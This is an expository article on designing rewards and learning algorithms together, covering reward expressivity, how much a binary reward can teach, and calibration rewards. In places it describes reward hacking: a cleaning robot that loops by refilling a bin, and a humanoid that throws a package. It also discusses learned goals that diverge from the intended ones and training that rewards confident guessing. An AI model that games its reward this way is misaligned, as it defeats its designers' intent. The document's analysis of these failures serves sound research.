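# Designing a Reward Signal and a Learning Algorithm Together So That the Learner Interprets the Reward as Intended

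## What does it mean for a learner to interpret a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using numerical scores, called rewards, that follow its actions. Somebody has to decide what earns a reward and which algorithm changes the program's behaviour in response. Work on reward design usually treats the algorithm as settled. Designing the two together means choosing each with the other in mind, so that the program behaves as intended.

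The *designer* is the person or team that chooses the reward and wants a certain behaviour. The *learner* is the algorithm, together with its model, that changes its behaviour in response to the reward. The *environment* is whatever the learner acts on, such as a simulated warehouse, a board game or a conversation. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the learner acts, the state changes, and the learner receives a reward, which is often zero. The *reward signal* consists of the numbers the learner receives during training or, in some set-ups, richer feedback such as comparisons. A *policy* is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each situation, and training consists of changing the policy.

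Most reinforcement learning algorithms aim at more than the next reward. Their target is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, write it as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

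where $s$ is a state, $a$ an action, $R$ the reward function and $\gamma$ the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward three steps away counts for about 0.73 of the same reward now; at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. One of their examples is an agent crossing a grid, with +10 for reaching the goal square and −1 for every other square it enters. A route of four moves brings three −1s and then the 10, which makes 7 before discounting. A route of six moves makes 5. The −1 therefore works as a charge for time. It does not mean that the move was a mistake, although nothing in the number itself rules that meaning out.

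*Interpretation* here means the way a learning algorithm turns reward signals into a policy. It need not involve understanding, and even a few lines of code that add up numbers interpret a reward in this sense. The *intended* interpretation is one that produces behaviour the designer accepts, both in training and in use.

### The map from reward to policy

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact statement of the designer's problem, building on a formulation by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto from 2009. The designer has an instruction $I$, for instance that a humanoid robot should walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. A learning algorithm $L$ takes an environment $E$ and a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, $L(E,R)$. A score function $S$ compares the behaviour of that policy with the instruction.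 The problem is to find

$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R} \; S(L(E, R), I)$$

that is, the reward function whose trained policy scores highest.

The formula does not require $R^{\star}$ to describe what the designer wants. A reward that looks odd qualifies if it leads the learner to the right behaviour, and a limited learner may do best with such a reward. A reward that exactly matches the true measure of performance can fail. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that such a reward is often *sparse*, such as a 1 on success and nothing before it. A learner that almost never succeeds by chance then has almost nothing to learn from.

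Lee and colleagues automate the search for $R^{\star}$. GPT-5, which handles both text and images, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions as code. A policy trains on each one in simulation, and the model then examines videos of the results and revises the code. The humanoid tasks use eight candidates a round for five rounds, or 40 trained policies. The main comparison is with Eureka, an earlier system that revises its rewards from numerical statistics alone. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid got the package to the target by throwing it. A success rate does not distinguish a throw from a push. Lee and colleagues add an alignment score that can, but GPT-4.1 produces it by rating videos on a five-point scale, so the score relies on a model's opinion in place of the designer's.

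Throughout the search $L$ stays fixed. Every policy trains with the same standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and the maximum ranges over $R$ alone. Joint design lets both vary:

$$(R^{\star}, L^{\star}) \in \arg\max_{R,\,L} \; S(L(E, R), I)$$

The best pair of reward and algorithm scores at least as high as the best reward for one fixed algorithm, provided that algorithm is among the candidates. But finding that pair by trying five algorithms with every reward would turn 40 training runs into 200. It is more practical to work out how a given algorithm responds to a given kind of signal, and to choose both accordingly.

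The same reward may produce different policies if other inputs to learning change. *MLREF* (2026) defines the learned policy as the output of an optimisation algorithm applied to the environment and the reward, which makes the algorithm one of those inputs. Despite this definition, the paper claims that the choice of reward function "entirely determines" the learned behaviour, because the reward is the only task-specific part of the objective. That would hold for an ideal learner facing a problem with a single best policy. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also counts the number of training iterations and the initial conditions among the inputs. Booth and colleagues treat the dependence on the algorithm as a practical hazard, because a designer who tunes a reward by trial and error can overfit it to the algorithm at hand.

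### One reward, four learners

Suppose a cleaning robot receives +1 immediately after it empties a bin and 0 at all other times. The room has one full bin. The designer has not considered that the robot's arm can also put the rubbish back. Emptying and refilling the bin each take one step.

A learner that sums discounted rewards compares whole sequences of future rewards. If the robot empties the bin and stops, the return is 1. If it empties, refills and empties the bin again without end, the return at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + \dots = 1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.26. The loop has the higher return at any discount factor above zero. Getting high reward from behaviour the designer did not want is called *reward hacking*. The designer could change the reward by giving −1 for each refill, which lowers the return of the endless loop to about 0.53, below the 1 for stopping. Or the designer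 could change the learner by setting $\gamma$ to 0. This removes the loop's advantage over stopping, but it also removes any advantage of walking down the corridor to the next full bin.

Other algorithms treat the +1 as a judgment that the action just taken was right. Such a learner estimates which action will bring the most approval in each situation and takes it. Refilling never earned approval, so the learner has no reason to repeat the loop. The corridor is still a problem, because walking never earned approval either, and the designer would have to reward each useful step. Rewards designed to be summed can badly mislead this kind of learner. In the grid example, every move but the last brings −1, so the learner would treat each correct step as wrong and have no basis for preferring one direction to another. When a person gives the rewards by pressing a button, which kind of signal they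 send is an empirical question, which Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*.

A learner can also treat the reward rule as evidence about a goal it cannot observe. Suppose it starts out thinking the designer is equally likely to want clean rooms or as many emptyings as possible. If the designer wrote the rule for a building where refilling was impossible, either goal would have led to the same rule, so the rule does not shift the odds. In a new building where the arm can refill bins, a cautious learner empties the full bin, which is good under both goals, and leaves the rubbish out, since putting it back is bad under one of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes learners built along these lines. They treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the context it was written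 for, and the paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking.

The inference is only as good as the learner's assumptions about the designer. An engineer testing how many openings a bin's hinge will survive wants the loop, but a robot that assumes otherwise would empty the bin once and stop. A mismatch between what the learner assumes about the source of its feedback and how that source behaves is called *misspecification*. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) warns that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

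The remaining learner makes the least use of the reward. Marvin Minsky described the principle in *Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of *The Society of Mind*. If one small process in a mind has helped to set off another, reward makes it easier for the first to set off the second again, and perhaps harder for it to set off anything else. He built a machine called the Snarc on this idea, using forty connected units. In a cleaning robot of this type, whatever computation ran just before the +1 becomes more likely to run again, whether or not it was useful. This includes the reach and the lift, but also a half-turn to the left that happened to come first. No part of the robot predicts rewards or compares futures, so the 5.26 on offer does not influence what it does. The loop can still appear, depending on what the robot happens to try. If the arm once drops the rubbish back by accident and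 then empties the bin again, the next +1 may strengthen the dropping along with the rest.

Real algorithms can fit more than one of these descriptions. *Policy gradient* methods make rewarded actions more probable in proportion to their estimated *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. These updates strengthen actions, much as in Minsky's account, but they are also designed to raise the expected return, which is what the summing learner compares. Early in training, or where the robot has tried few alternatives, the strengthening mechanism is probably the better predictor of what the policy will do. After thorough exploration and long training, the algorithm should look more like the summing learner.

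### The reward, the designer's goal and the learned goal

Discussions of reward often fail to distinguish the designer's goal, the reward, and whatever the trained system ends up pursuing. The designer's goal exists before any code does. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) represent this goal as a preference ordering over trajectories, where a trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions. They call a reward function "human-aligned" if it adheres to that ordering.

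*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the *true reward* $r^{*}$, a function that represents the designer's preferences between outcomes, from the *proxy reward* $\hat r$, an approximation that the agent optimises instead. For a cleaning robot, a point per emptied bin is a proxy. Even a direct reward for cleanliness can still differ from the true reward. *Reward is not enough* (2022) gives the example of a robot that could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. The paper proposes that the designer add task-specific constraints, and more of them as the robot becomes more capable.

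The learned goal is harder to define, partly because the usual vocabulary omits it. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* describes designers as translating their own goals into goals for the agent, which the reward function represents. This is accurate enough for a planner, a program that takes the reward function as input and computes a course of action from it, but it is an assumption for a neural network. Rewards affect the network only by changing its parameters during training, and they may stop afterwards while the policy keeps running.

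Suppose that in every training building the full bins stood under a lamp. A robot that heads for lamps and empties what it finds there would collect the same rewards as one that heads for full bins. In a building with a lamp over the fish tank, the first robot would empty the tank, even though neither the reward function nor the designer's goal had changed. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in a position paper that highly capable systems, if developers train them like today's models, could acquire internally represented goals that differ from the intended ones and persist outside the training situations. Their argument is about hypothetical systems, and they do not measure how often this happens. The lamp example assumes much less, only a training set in which pursuing either goal earns the same rewards. Some policies may not have a goal at all, such as a table of which action earned approval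 in which situation.

Faults can also hide each other. If a robot has a hackable reward but its algorithm is too weak to discover the loop, it will still clean the room. Because the score $S$ measures behaviour, the designer sees nothing wrong and may reuse the same reward with a stronger learner.

### Reward engineering

Daniel Dewey (2014) generalized this difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, arguing that as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both more important and harder. The bin is a small example, since a robot whose arm cannot refill the bin cannot exploit the rule. Ibrahim and colleagues read Dewey's paper as a call for alternative ways of guiding such agents. A more recent post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, complains that the people working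 hardest to build highly capable reinforcement learners have given little thought to how to design rewards.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, adopted Dewey's term. His short sketch on Arbital, *Reward engineering*, applies it to methods that replace an objective too hard to optimise with a more manageable proxy defined by a machine learning system. In a generative adversarial model, for example, one program learns to produce realistic samples by fooling a second program that tries to tell them from real ones.

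Christiano also stated the problem more exactly. An agent A acts for one episode and leaves a transcript. An evaluation turns the transcript into a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes A to maximise it. The evaluator may consult a second agent, H, as often as necessary; H is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The problem is to design the evaluation so that A's best strategy is to make good decisions too. The evaluation succeeds if the designer will be happy with A's behaviour whenever A learns to receive a high reward. This set-up assumes that A does learn to receive a high reward, and relies entirely on the evaluation to make the resulting behaviour good. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it sets aside the learner that never reaches a high reward, and it gives no assurance about a learner that reaches one in training by following the lamps.

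Evaluation is still difficult. Suppose A is asked to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with small changes. A needs to look at only one picture to copy it, but H may need to check every existing picture to detect the copy, so H can be much smarter than A and still give the copy the highest score. Christiano hoped that H could also inspect how A arrived at its answer.

The obvious alternative is to reward A for behaving as H would, but the learner's own abilities matter here too. H builds block towers quickly, and 99 in 100 stay up. A is clumsier, and its towers always fall when it builds quickly. A should build slowly, but H never does. A fast attempt that collapses at least resembles H's one failure in a hundred, so a reward for resemblance favours it over slow building. Christiano suggested that H might adapt its demonstrations to what A can manage, guided by a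 program that learns to tell the two agents' behaviour apart, but he was unsure whether this would work.

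## What can a reward signal express?

Christiano's evaluation has to score a whole episode with one number. Reinforcement learning in general allows a number at every step, but it also assumes that numbers are enough to express a goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives at each step. If the hypothesis is true, a designer whose reward goes wrong has not found the right one yet. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

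### Five conditions on a goal

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" represents a goal as preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The environment limits which histories can happen but is not part of the goal. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action expresses the goal if its expected sum ranks policies exactly as the preferences do. Such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

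*Completeness* requires either a preference or indifference between every pair of lotteries. A hospital manager who has no view on how a quieter ward compares with a cleaner one violates completeness. *Transitivity* rules out cyclic preferences. If the manager prefers mopping to dusting, dusting to polishing and polishing to mopping, no assignment of numbers can represent those preferences.

*Independence* is easier to violate with a sensible goal. Suppose the manager wants as many clean rooms as possible, provided that the chance of a breakage stays at or below 10% a day. Careful cleaning does 5 rooms at a 5% risk and hurried cleaning does 8 at 15%, so the manager prefers careful cleaning. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works at all, careful cleaning averages 2.5 rooms at a 2.5% risk and hurried cleaning averages 4 rooms at 7.5%. Both are now within the limit, so the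 manager switches to hurried cleaning. This switch violates independence, which requires that mixing two options equally with the same third option does not change their order. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained problems.

*Continuity* fails when one concern has absolute priority. Suppose the manager ranks a clean room above a dirty one, and a dirty room above an injured patient. The axiom requires that some lottery between the clean room and the injury be exactly as good as the dirty room. If the manager would accept no risk of injury for the sake of cleaning, no such lottery exists. A reward function with a finite penalty for injury can't capture this preference, because some risk of injury will always be small enough to be worth taking for a clean room.

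These four axioms guarantee a utility $u$ for every history, and that already yields a reward of a kind: at each step, pay the amount by which the step changed the utility of the history so far. But computing that payment may require a complete memory of the episode. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes the need for memory. With it, the utility of a first step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is

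$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that may differ from step to step. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them, but cannot reverse it. Suppose the manager is comparing two cleaning methods and wants the robot to mop one room and vacuum the other. After mopping the first room, vacuuming the second is better. After vacuuming the first, mopping the second is better. The first step reverses the order of what follows, so no reward of this kind fits.

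The theorem does not show how many real goals satisfy the axioms. Exceptions are not unusual, because instructions about safety often include limits and absolute priorities. Psychologists have also shown that human choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from how they pursue them. That may be enough to defend the hypothesis, but it is little help to a designer who has to derive a reward from people's choices.

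### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier asked the question about behaviour in a known environment. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. They considered three kinds of task and found that each includes tasks no Markov reward can express. The first kind specifies a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than the rest. The second ranks policies, perhaps with some excellent, some to avoid at all costs and no opinion on others. The third ranks trajectories, so it can cover an instruction such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

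The mop-and-vacuum task is a version of their smallest interesting example. The robot visits room 1, then room 2, and the state is just the room it is in. Mopping then vacuuming must score higher than mopping twice. Since the first step is the same, vacuuming room 2 must earn more than mopping it. But vacuuming then mopping must also score higher than vacuuming twice, so mopping room 2 must earn more than vacuuming it. No rewards can satisfy both requirements. The same problem arises when an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

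Some of their other counterexamples are less troubling. One requires a policy to behave in a certain way in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such requirements because policies that produce identical histories achieve a goal equally well.

For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues give a test that either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. To get a policy's value, multiply the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state by the reward there, and add up the results. The designer can compute these counts from the environment, so only the rewards are unknown. The test takes the acceptable policies and a "fringe" of policies that differ from one of them in a single action. It looks for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a value at least $\varepsilon$ lower, with $\varepsilon$ as large as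 possible. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, the reward works. In the two-room task, the fringe consists of mopping twice and vacuuming twice. Whatever the rewards, the values of these two policies add up to the same total as the values of the two acceptable ones, so they cannot both be worse, and $\varepsilon$ cannot rise above zero.

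The test covered random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, with 200 sets for each setting. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward could express, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. This shows that the failures are not confined to contrived examples, although random sets in tiny environments are weak evidence of how often a reward would fail to express a designer's real goals.

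In a further experiment, Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to design a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They accepted only two policies, both very cautious near the fire. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, quickly found one of them when trained on the designed reward. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Designing the reward required a full description of the grid and a list of acceptable policies, and a designer who has both may have little need for learning. The result also may not transfer to other environments, since they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward suits them all. They leave out the other use of reward, guiding the learner along the way, for instance through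 shaping bonuses that don't change the best policy.

The test should, in one respect, be stricter for a weak learner than for a strong one. It is easy to make one fixed policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 whenever the learner does what that policy would do, and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this standard too weak because learners in complex environments seldom find the optimal policy. The reward must therefore also rank the imperfect policies that they do find.

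### Several objectives, risk and lost options

Under the stricter standard, Skalse and Abate examine three classes of goal. The first involves several objectives at once, such as cleanliness and quiet. A single Markov reward can express a combination of objectives only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum, such as 3 points per clean room minus 1 per noisy minute. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express giving one objective strict priority, maximizing whichever objective is doing worse, or maximizing one objective once the other has reached a threshold. The result extends a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

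Their second class is aversion to risk. They give the example of a choice between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing. A designer might prefer the certain 5, even though the gamble's expected value is 5.5. Economists usually model this preference with a utility function that flattens as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the total, a learner with no points gets a utility of 2.24 from the certain option and an expected utility of 1.66 from the gamble. If the learner already has 100 points, the certain option gives $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$ and the gamble gives the average of $\sqrt{111}$ and $\sqrt{100}$, about 10.27, so the gamble is better. The right choice depends on the points so far, and a reward for the current step contains no record of them.

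Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. One return therefore cannot be the square root, logarithm or any other nonlinear function of the other. In a particular environment, a designer may be able to find a reward that produces such a nonlinear relationship, because many conceivable trajectories cannot occur there. But this requires detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward would not have the same effect elsewhere.

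The third class, which they call *modal* tasks, concerns what the learner could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. In a building with one known one-way door, a penalty for going through that door expresses the instruction. If the door is moved, the penalty is in the wrong place. For any modal task, some ordinary reward works in each environment, but no single ordinary reward works in all of them unless the task isn't truly modal. This matters for robots that train in simulation, because a rule about staying out of reach of danger may be less affected by errors in the simulation than a rule about avoiding danger itself.

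### Changing the signal or changing the learner

These limits apply to one kind of signal used in one way, not to what machines can learn in general, and a designer can change either the signal or how the learner uses it.

The signal for the two-room task needs a memory, which a *reward machine* can provide. Reward machines, described by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues in 2018, are small programs that move between a few internal states as events occur and give different rewards in each. Here the machine would move to "mopped" or "vacuumed" after the first room, then give a reward of 1 only for using the other method in the second. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce rankings of policies that Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating which events should happen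 and in what order, can also produce such rankings, but it misses some that Markov rewards capture.

The learner has to be able to use the memory. If Q-learning receives only the room number as input, vacuuming room 2 is sometimes worth 1 and sometimes 0, and nothing in the input explains the difference. Adding the machine's state to the input solves that. Alternatively, the learner can learn from whole episodes. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), an agent moved around a grid for 30 steps and received a 1 only if it spent the last three steps at or next to a goal whose location changed each episode. A basic policy gradient method learned the task from this one number per episode, although no single state determined it.

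A reward made of several numbers can take the place of memory. If one number counts mopped rooms and the other counts vacuumed rooms, the two acceptable policies both produce (1, 1), while the others produce (2, 0) and (0, 2). A learner that adds the numbers gets 2 in every case, so it cannot distinguish the policies. One that maximises the smaller number gets 1 for the acceptable policies and 0 for the rest. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for every set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that involve no chance, some set of Markov rewards characterises that set. The restriction to deterministic policies matters here because a robot that tossed a coin between mopping both rooms and vacuuming both would also average (1, 1), the same as the acceptable policies.

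The designer has a similar choice for risk aversion. They can give a reward at the end of the episode equal to the square root of the total and show the learner its running total, or keep the original rewards and use an existing algorithm that accounts for risk. For modal tasks, the designer can give the reward function a map of the environment as an input, or have the learner estimate which states it can still reach.

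Memory in the signal does not help with the breakage limit or with absolute priority for patients' safety. Those goals violate independence and continuity, and the expected sum of any reward, however much history it depends on, satisfies both. The learner's objective has to change. Skalse and Abate note that algorithms already exist for strict priorities and for constraints, and they sketch a general method. Let $J_1, \dots, J_k$ be the policy's expected returns under $k$ rewards and $U$ a smooth function that combines them as the designer wishes. A policy gradient method can then follow

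$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i} \, \nabla J_i$$

If $U$ is a smooth approximation to the smaller of two returns, the weight shifts during training to whichever return is lower, which cannot happen with a fixed weighted sum.

Text can convey more than any of these signals. Unlike a reward of 0, the comment "you vacuumed both rooms" identifies the mistake. But a policy gradient update multiplies by a number, so it cannot use a sentence directly. The designer must either turn the comment into numbers, perhaps by marking individual steps, or use a learner that trains on text. Language models can train on text because they learn to predict it word by word, so their designers can compare the two approaches.

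### How much a single mark can teach

Much of the recent reinforcement learning on language models uses a mark of right or wrong at the end of an answer, from an automatic check. Developers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. How much information the mark carries depends on how predictable it is. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

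bits. At a 50% success rate this is exactly 1 bit, the most that a two-way mark can carry. At 1%, a success is worth 6.64 bits but comes only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth about 0.0145 bits. The average is $0.066 + 0.014$, or about 0.08 bits. A model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets 0.08. The same exam is therefore about twelve times as informative for a learner that passes half the time as for one that almost always fails. The blog post *bits per sample* uses this to explain why it helps to order tasks by difficulty as the learner improves, and why self-play has been so productive, since an opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the win rate close to 50%.

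The post compares a right-or-wrong mark with supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer. An untrained model choosing among 100,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write, learns about 16.6 bits from seeing the right one and about 0.0002 bits from a mark on its guess. The post also claims that the mark becomes more informative than the right answer once the success rate passes 50%. This seems to be a mistake, because the right answer also reveals whether the guess was right, so on average it carries at least as much information as the mark. For example, if a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the right answer carries 1.5 bits on average, and a mark on the model's first choice carries 1.

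The gap widens over whole episodes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that ordinary text prediction offers at most 16 bits per token early in training and perhaps 3 later on. An episode of reasoning may run to more than 10,000 tokens before the reward arrives, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is less than a millionth of a bit per token. The essay presents these figures as upper limits, since a learner may not absorb all the information available. It also notes that a bit about whether a program works may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a stranger's comment. It suggests, as a hypothesis, that the narrow signal will limit models' breadth more than their depth.

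Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested a consequence of the same argument. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If reinforcement learning conveys little information, a tiny add-on should be able to store it. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt it could supply at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on for that model, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training the whole model. The result fits the theory, although it shows how much capacity the task needed rather than how many bits the model learned.

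Theory supports the obvious remedy of more frequent marks. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies a learner that receives a yes or no for each segment of an episode. The higher the segment's true reward, the more likely a yes. If one bad action lowers an episode's total reward from 5 to 4, the paper's formula gives a drop in the chance of a yes for the whole episode from 99.3% to 98.2%, which is hard to notice. If the episode is instead split into five segments worth 1 each, and the bad action reduces one of them to 0, the chance of a yes for that segment falls from 73% to 50%. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the result to learners that must also discover how the environment works. In its guarantee, the difficulty of learning the reward grows exponentially with the length of the segments. Useful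 marks within an episode are harder to obtain in practice. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) notes that they require domain-specific engineering, and describes the plain right-or-wrong reward as a filter on finished programs that gives no guidance on the steps towards them.

Written answers can supply guidance that a reward signal does not. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic exercises in diagnosing failed training runs. After imitating 1,200 example answers, a language model scored 0.785 on the hard exercises. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning from the same starting point raised the score only from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen steps is very little training, so that comparison favours imitation. But 60 steps of reinforcement learning after imitation also added only 0.22 points on familiar exercises,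 which was within the margin of error, and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. The grader gave partial credit, so having too few possible scores does not explain the result. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the remaining errors were the same in every attempt. Their algorithm, GRPO, learns by comparing several attempts at one question, so it learns nothing when they all score the same.

Expert answers are not always available, though, and imitation cannot easily take a model beyond them. The bit counts do not yet explain why training on single marks works as well as it does, which is the subject of *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists as an open question when right-or-wrong marks are enough and when richer supervision is necessary. It also reports that changing the learner's objective to maximise the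 logarithm of the success rate can outperform GRPO when many questions start out very hard. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%.

### What a right-or-wrong mark leaves out

A reward signal can grade every answer accurately and still train the wrong behaviour. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. When a model is 10% sure of its answer, guessing has an expected reward of 0.1 and abstaining has 0, so training favours guessing. A correct answer also gets the same reward whether the model reached it by sound reasoning or by a lucky guess.

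Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty of $c$. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. This works if the designer knows the right threshold in advance, but a doctor and someone doing a crossword would want different thresholds.

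Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence instead. It gives an answer and a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasts. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward simplifies to $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The second part is zero only when the stated confidence is accurate. The first part grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A 10% guess with a claimed confidence of 90% now expects −0.63. With an honest 10% it expects 0.01. That is still slightly more than the 0 for a wrong answer at zero confidence, so this reward does not teach the model to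 abstain. It teaches the model to attach an honest number to its guess, and users can then apply whatever threshold they like.

The reward needs both the correctness mark and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest 50% answer would have an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns 0.

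Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model could not always know the answer. They then grouped answers by stated confidence and measured *calibration error*, the average gap between that confidence and the actual share of right answers. Calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the combined one, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

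Part of that contrast arises because the ordinary model was never trained to state a confidence. A fairer comparison keeps the ordinary reward and trains a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. This approach had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and tied with the combined reward at 0.10 on mathematics, but it requires running two large models. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less, and its error on HotpotQA was 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of only 0.09 even without that reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

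On six other sets of questions, reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward raised the model's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. The error was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.24 with the second-model approach. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same formula, correctness minus the Brier score, and also aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

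## Why does the same feedback teach different learners different things?

In the calibration experiments, the reward came from a formula, and its designers knew what the algorithm would do with it. Rewards can also come from a person who watches the learner and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. That person usually knows little about the algorithm and has to make assumptions about how it will interpret the feedback. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied these assumptions by asking people to train virtual dogs.

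### The garden path

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues designed a task in which two reasonable assumptions about the learner call for different feedback. A dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, and the house is at the top right. The four tiles at the bottom right are a garden, and the others form a path. The teacher wants the dog to go up, up, right and right, so that it reaches the house without touching the garden. After each step the teacher sets a slider that runs from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

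A *reward-maximising* learner sums discounted rewards, like the cleaning robot that kept refilling its bin. With $f$ for the feedback, it values an action at

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + \max_{\pi} E_{\pi}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

An *action-signalling* learner treats the feedback as evidence about the policy $\pi^{*}$ that the teacher has in mind. It starts with a probability for each possible policy and updates it by Bayes' rule on the history $h_t$ of steps and feedback:

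$$P(\pi^{*} \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^{*}) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^{*})$$

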